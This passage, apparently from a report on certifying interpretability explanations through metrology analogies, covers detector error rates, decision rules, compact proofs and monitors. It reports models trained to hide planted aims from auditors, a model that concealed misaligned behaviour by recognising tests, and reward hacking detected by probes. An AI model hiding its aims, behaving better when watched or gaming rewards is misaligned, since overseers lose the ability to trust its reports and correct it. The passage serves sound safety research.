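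### From flagged cases to a true rate

The second step of calibration is to correct a detector's raw counts, which researchers can do if they have used known-answer cases to measure how often it is wrong. Suppose a detector is meant to flag answers that depended on a hidden hint. In tests, it flags 90% of the answers that did (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of those that didn't (its specificity). It then flags 10% of a new set of answers.

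The flagged answers are a mixture of real cases and false alarms. If the true rate is $\pi$, then $0.10=0.90\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)$, and so

$$\pi=\frac{0.10-0.05}{0.90+0.95-1}=\frac{0.05}{0.85}\approx 5.9\%.$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 depended on a hint. The detector caught 53 of them, and the other 47 flags were false alarms.

The estimate depends heavily on the detector's specificity. If the specificity on real models is only 0.92, the true rate is $0.02/0.82\approx 2.4\%$, less than half the earlier estimate.

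| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9.1% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 5.9% | 53% |
| 0.92 | 2.4% | 22% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

A small error in specificity matters so much because the detector should pass nearly all the answers. Sensitivity matters less here. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate only to 6.7%.

A small test set alone can produce this much uncertainty. If the specificity of 0.95 came from a test in which the detector passed 190 of 200 answers without a hint, its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 0.98. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, even if the test cases were exactly like real ones.

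Audits of models with planted aims often measure only sensitivity, but this calculation also needs specificity. In AuditBench, all 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the auditor can make ten guesses about each. The auditor's success rate is a kind of sensitivity, but measuring specificity would require models with no planted behaviour.

### Reference materials that behave like real samples

The correction also assumes that the detector makes the same errors on ordinary models as on built ones. Medical laboratories face this problem when they calibrate with a manufactured reference material instead of patients' blood. They require the material to be commutable, meaning that results from different measurement procedures must be related in the same way for the material as for real samples.

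Suppose two procedures for measuring cholesterol agree on patients' blood, but one gives a result 10% lower than the other on a freeze-dried reference serum because drying changed how the serum reacts. Even if the serum's certified value is correct, using it to calibrate the procedure that gave the lower result would make patients' results about 10% too high.

Laboratories can check commutability without knowing any patient's true cholesterol, because they only compare how the two procedures relate to each other. Researchers could likewise compare how two faithfulness scores relate on built networks and on ordinary ones. In a related comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on three networks for each of 11 tasks (one compiled with Tracr, one from InterpBench that was trained to contain the circuit, and one trained in the ordinary way). They then measured each network's accuracy after removing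 the parts that ACDC had rejected. The results for the ordinary networks correlated more strongly with the InterpBench results than with the Tracr results. This supports using InterpBench instead of Tracr, but only for small networks with a single task. A check like this would also miss any error that affected both scores equally.

Models with planted behaviours don't behave like one another, which is already evidence of a problem. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They taught the model the behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations. They then trained it not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

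| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Auditor with chat only | Average with tools that read or change activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Documents | Stricter | | 3.5 points lower than chat only |
| Conversations | Stricter | | 3.8 points lower than chat only |

Tools that look inside a model helped the auditor on the models in the first row but made the auditor slightly worse on those with the stricter training, so testing only the first row would have been misleading. Average success across all the tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group (first row) to 22.2% on the hardest (last row). The best tool overall, which had the model continue pieces of plain text, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat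 plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Marks and colleagues' model also learned its aim from documents, which may have made it easier to audit than a model that picked one up another way. They warn that a real aim could come from influences spread thinly through the training data, without any document stating it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow extra training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model. But both groups trained their models to hide what they had learned, which could make them harder to audit than an ordinary model, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

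Until somebody does, it would be safer to repeat the correction with the error rates from each kind of built model and report the whole range. For example, if a detector of hidden aims has a specificity of 95% and flags 10% of the models tested, the estimated share with hidden aims is about 11% at a sensitivity of 51.3% and about 29% at a sensitivity of 22.2%.

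## Deciding whether the evidence justifies a certificate

A calibration certificate lets people rely on an instrument without repeating the laboratory's work. A certificate for an explanation of a neural network would need the same fields filled in. Trying to complete one for a well-studied circuit shows which fields researchers can already fill.

### What goes on a calibration certificate

Most calibration laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence. According to NIST (2018), the US measurement institute, a certificate must give the conditions that influenced the result, the uncertainty in the same units as the quantity measured, and evidence that the result is traceable. Quality Magazine says a certificate is a technical record, so it needs enough detail for someone to repeat the work.

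A certificate covers only the items it identifies. The calibration number on a sample certificate from NIST (2019), for example, applies only to one set of weights. A second set from the same factory would need its own certificate, as would a network whose parameters had changed.

The table compares a certificate for the cheap thermometer with a draft for the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

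| Field | Thermometer | Circuit for indirect objects | Can anyone fill it for the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Serial number | The exact weights of GPT-2 small and the list of 26 heads | Yes |
| Measurand | Error of the reading at 37 °C | Normalised share of the model's average margin that the circuit keeps under mean ablation | Yes |
| Method | Comparison in a stirred bath | The formula, the order of averaging and the source of the replacement values | Yes |
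| Conditions | Depth of immersion, room temperature | Sentence templates, names and number of prompts | Yes |
| Result | 0.40 °C too high | 0.956 | Yes |
| Reference | A better thermometer | The full model's outputs for the score; nothing for the mechanism | In part |
| Uncertainty | 0.07 °C at 95% confidence | Variation between prompts; nothing for errors in the claimed mechanism | In part |
| Traceability | Chain of calibrations to a national laboratory | No chain leads to an established mechanism | No |
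| Conformity | Within 0.5 °C, by a stated rule | No agreed limit | No |

The filled fields make a respectable test report. With them, another laboratory could repeat the measurement, and a reader wouldn't confuse the 0.956 with the same circuit's lower score under a different ablation. The report would also need to list, among the conditions, that the prompts include very few of GPT-2's mistakes, most of which the circuit doesn't reproduce.

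The empty fields all concern the mechanism. The draft certifies how much of a margin the 26 heads preserve, but not that some of them are "name movers".

### Decision rules

To say that an item passes, a laboratory needs a decision rule, an agreed procedure for turning a measured value and its uncertainty into a verdict. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, describes two common types of rule.

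Under simple acceptance, an item passes if the measured value is within the limits, provided that the uncertainty is small enough. Laboratories often express this condition as a minimum capability index,

$$C_{95}=\frac{T_U-T_L}{2U_{95}},$$

where $T_U$ and $T_L$ are the upper and lower limits and the measured value plus or minus $U_{95}$ is the 95% interval. In UKAS's example, a room has to be between 18 °C and 22 °C and the index has to be at least 5, so $U_{95}$ can be no more than 0.4 °C. Even then, an item measured exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being outside it.

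A guard band reduces that risk by narrowing the range of measured values that pass. Laboratories typically narrow it by $U_{95}$ at each limit, which keeps the risk of wrongly passing an item to about 2.5%. If a calibration error must be within 0.02 mm and $U_{95}$ is 0.002 mm, only measured errors of up to 0.018 mm pass.

Suppose a customer wants a circuit's faithfulness to be between 0.90 and 1.10. The upper limit is necessary because some circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. The laboratory measures 0.93 with a $U_{95}$ of 0.05. This is within the limits, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 12% chance that the true value is below 0.90. With a guard band equal to $U_{95}$, only values from 0.95 to 1.05 pass, so this circuit doesn't pass. The rule could also allow a retest. If more prompts reduced $U_{95}$ to 0.02 and the value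 stayed at 0.93, the circuit would pass.

Getting the inputs right is harder than doing the arithmetic. The 0.05 would cover only variation between prompts, and a guard band can't protect against errors left out of the uncertainty. Also, nobody has established that 0.90 is good enough for a particular decision.

Some claims about mechanisms assign a category rather than a number, such as the claim that an attention head copies names. Laboratories also have rules for reporting categories. In UKAS's example, a laboratory may report an examiner's classification of a sample's smell only if the laboratory prepared the sample correctly and kept it at the right temperature, and the examiner is at least 99.5% reliable in a daily proficiency test. A similar rule for labels on heads or features would need proficiency tests with known answers, which at present means using networks built for the purpose.

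UKAS also points out that most calibrations need no verdict. The laboratory reports the value and its uncertainty, and the customer decides whether they are good enough. An explanation's fidelity is probably best reported this way for now.

### Whether anyone can issue one

As of December 2026, there appears to be no accredited scheme for certifying that an explanation is faithful. Companies can get their AI management certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers an organisation's procedures, not whether a particular circuit is right.

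The methods may not be ready for such a scheme. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". An accreditation body could perhaps already approve a laboratory to run one precisely specified ablation test, since the laboratory would only need to perform the test competently. But the resulting certificate would have the same gaps as the draft.

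### No failures in 300 tests

Statistics can give a guarantee without a reference for the mechanism if the explanation makes testable predictions. For example, one explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names a capital is that it first works out the state. This explanation predicts the results of swaps like Texas for California. Suppose a laboratory tries such swaps on 300 randomly chosen pairs of cities, and the prediction is right every time.

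If the prediction fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

If no test fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A bound of 1% means that an explanation whose predictions failed more than 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the explanation is 99% likely to be correct.

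The bound also requires that the test cases are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the cases in use, and that the laboratory notices every failure. The table shows how the bound changes when these conditions don't hold.

| Situation | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 independent tests, no failures | 1.0% |
| The same, with one failure | 1.6% |
| The laboratory tested 20 explanations and reports one that had no failures | 2.0% |
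| The grader misses half of the failures | 2.0% |
| The 300 prompts are ten near-copies each of 30 cases | 9.5% |
| One in five cases in use is of a kind that was never in the test | 21% |
| The developer has changed the model | None until someone repeats the test |

Reporting the best of several explanations weakens the bound because some will pass by luck. An explanation that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If a laboratory tries 20 such explanations on separate sets of prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The laboratory can correct for this by replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20 in the formula, which gives a bound of 2.0%, or by testing its chosen explanation again on new cases.

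Selecting the cases can do more damage. If researchers drop the prompts on which the explanation failed, the remaining 300 provide no bound. They can legitimately filter prompts before seeing the results, but the bound then covers only prompts that pass the filter. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. A test limited to those prompts would leave the rest uncovered, even if it found no failures.

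A grader that misses failures makes the failure rate look lower than it is. If the grader detects a share $s$ of failures, the bound on the failure rate has to be divided by $s$. An average share can also hide gaps, since a grader that detects 95% of failures overall may miss every failure of one rare kind.

Near-copies are common because researchers often generate prompts from templates. In the worst case, all ten versions of a case succeed or fail together, and the laboratory has only as much evidence as 30 independent tests would provide.

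A change in the mix of cases can raise the bound a little or a lot. If every kind of case in use was also in the test, and none is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the bound rises to no more than 5%. But if a fifth of the cases are of a new kind, the explanation could fail on all of them, which gives the bound of 21%.

After the model changes, the old result is still suggestive, especially if the change was small. But the statistics don't limit how much a small change to the weights can alter the outcome of an intervention, and repeating 300 tests usually takes little compute.

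### Proofs that use an explanation

Unlike a sample, a proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove that the network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

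The simple explanation of these networks is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output.

A proof in this setting is a calculation on a network's weights, together with an argument that its result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The most obvious proof is to run the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of the network, but the work grows so fast with the length of the list that the researchers could do it only for lists of up to four numbers.

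The structure of the network allows a shorter proof. The head's output is a weighted mixture of each number's contribution, so Gross and colleagues could show that a network that is correct on certain simpler lists must also be correct on the full list. For the list (12, 31, 50, 7), each simpler list has 50 as its largest number, 7 in last place, and at most one other number, either 12 or 31. The number of cases to check is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

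Even shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and use the worst case for each. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It sets the unexplained parts to whatever values would do the most harm, rather than to zero or their average. If the network would still give the right answer with those values, its answer is right whatever those parts actually do.

Taking the worst case of each part of a calculation separately can make the bound much weaker than necessary. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts. For large numbers, the first part is 10 and the second is 0. For small numbers, the first is 0 and the second is 10. The lead is always 10, but adding the separate worst cases gives $0+0=0$, which proves nothing. If the explanation shows that the second part depends almost entirely on the size of the number, researchers can add its average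 for each size to the first part before taking the worst case. This recovers nearly all of the 10. In the real networks, a similar trick doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

| Proof | Proved accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Consider parts separately, with the averaging trick | 70.2% | 2 million |
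| The same without the trick | 34.9% | 2 million |
| A version with a cruder approximation of the direct path from the last number to the output | 0.0003% | 2 million |

All five bounds are valid, but the last is useless. In general, shorter proofs gave looser bounds.

Tightness also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Some of the proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Across the 151 networks, proofs of the same length tended to give higher bounds where this pattern fitted better. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for judging explanations of mechanisms, therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess any such explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. Such a score would depend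 on how skilfully someone turned the explanation into a proof, but not on a sample of prompts or a choice of average activations.

The main obstacle to certifying larger networks is the small errors that every simplification leaves behind. These errors often partly cancel in practice, but a proof has to assume that they don't unless someone can explain why they do. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became trivial. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up, and suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case. Their networks lack the MLPs and normalisation that ordinary language models have, and no one seems to have produced a useful compact proof for a language model in practical use.

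### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's, a property closer to faithfulness. They use neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a region. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to try to prove that the difference between the two outputs stays within a set limit.

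If $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ the circuit with everything else held at fixed values, and $Z$ a region of inputs, the guarantee is

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in } Z.$$

For an image classifier, $Z$ might contain a few photographs and every version of them in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A second guarantee keeps the photographs fixed and requires the circuit to match the network for *every* set of replacement values that the ablated parts could take on inputs in the region. This removes the arbitrary choice between zero, the average and values from another prompt, at least within that region.

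In tests on standard vision networks, this method found circuits with much stronger guarantees than ordinary circuit-finding methods. Hadad and colleagues report that even infinitesimal changes to an image could break the match for circuits checked only on samples.

These guarantees are more local than those of Gross and colleagues, which covered the whole input space of a tiny network. A circuit that provably matches the model near each of 50 photographs may fail to match it on another. Finding a circuit from which no single part can be removed can also take a lot of computation, because the number of verifier runs may grow with the square of the number of parts. For 10,000 parts, that is on the order of 100 million runs.

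### Why a proof doesn't single out one explanation

Hadad and colleagues include a small example in which quite different circuits match the network on every input. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

Here $\oplus$ means XOR. The network combines all six parts with XOR, so repeated terms cancel and the output is $x_2$.

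The part $v_1$ is a perfect circuit by itself, and so is the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$, because $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$. The two circuits share no parts, and each needs all of its parts to match the network on every input. Choosing the smallest circuit would select $v_1$, but small size isn't evidence that the network depends on $v_1$ alone. In fact, removing any one of the first five parts from the full network changes its output.

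Compact proofs have the same limitation, because the theorem is about the network's accuracy and the explanation only helps to prove it. Gross and colleagues' argument gives a valid bound for any network of the same design, even one that works in a completely different way, so a wrong explanation makes the bound loose rather than false. A tight bound is good evidence for the parts of the explanation that the proof relied on, but another explanation might lead to an equally tight bound. Running the network on every input gives the tightest bound without any explanation.

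### Usefulness instead of fidelity

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes to avoid much of this difficulty by judging tools on "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". The team had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, and concluded that it had learned little from the improvements. A perfect score would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a somewhat better but still imperfect score meant for what the autoencoders could do. The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing.

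They therefore recommend proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that resemble the real problem. Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had calculated this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, and the audit didn't require anything close to a full explanation of the model.

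This is a strong argument about where to spend research time. A task also has a result that people can check, which a mechanism lacks. For example, the certificate for a cheating detector could state the share of known cases it catches, its false alarm rate and how it compares with simpler methods. Anyone with suitable test cases could fill in those fields.

Fidelity is harder to do without when a result needs interpreting. The 8% is a better estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves outside tests only if the subtraction removed the model's recognition of tests and did little else, which is a claim about what happened inside the model. If the subtraction also made the model behave worse for some other reason, the 8% is too high. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out side effects of the intervention as a core difficulty of such work. They also count predicting the result of an intervention as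 a proxy task, so some of what they recommend is in effect a test of faithfulness.

Usefulness on a proxy task also has to carry over to the real task. In their own example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. Measuring usefulness instead of fidelity therefore doesn't remove the intended-use problem.

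Other critics worry more about what the approach would discourage. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that major scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have predicted their uses. Others replied that most progress comes from incremental work. In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric, rather than combining the two.

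In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes the pessimism behind the change of direction. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of its neurons, counting positive and negative activation separately, have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If this is right, researchers could often explain a model through its own neurons, and a certificate would not have to account for a substitute model's errors. It would still need evidence of how the neurons affect the output. Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how strictly a single job is defined and how much weight is given to weak activations.

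### What the laboratories claim for their tools

Lindsey explained on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the worry that models' written reasoning will become less reliable for monitoring them.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This fits the evidence that text descriptions often get details wrong. A monitor can tolerate many such errors if a person investigates each alert, but a missed case produces no alert.

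Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes a bolder claim. It reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by cheating) and probes that detect it in real time. Known cases of cheating can test whether the probes work, but they can't establish that the model knows it is cheating, because Šekrst and Geld's objection to reading internal states as beliefs applies here too. A company can buy the probe as an alarm without settling that question, but would need to settle it to prove intent.

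A text-based monitor that misses half of all problems can still be worth adding to an existing monitor. Suppose the existing monitor catches 80% of problems. If the two monitors' misses are independent, only 10% of problems get past both. But if the text-based monitor misses every problem that the existing one misses, 20% still get through and adding it achieves nothing. A laboratory can't tell which is true from each monitor's detection rate alone, so it would have to test both on the same known cases.
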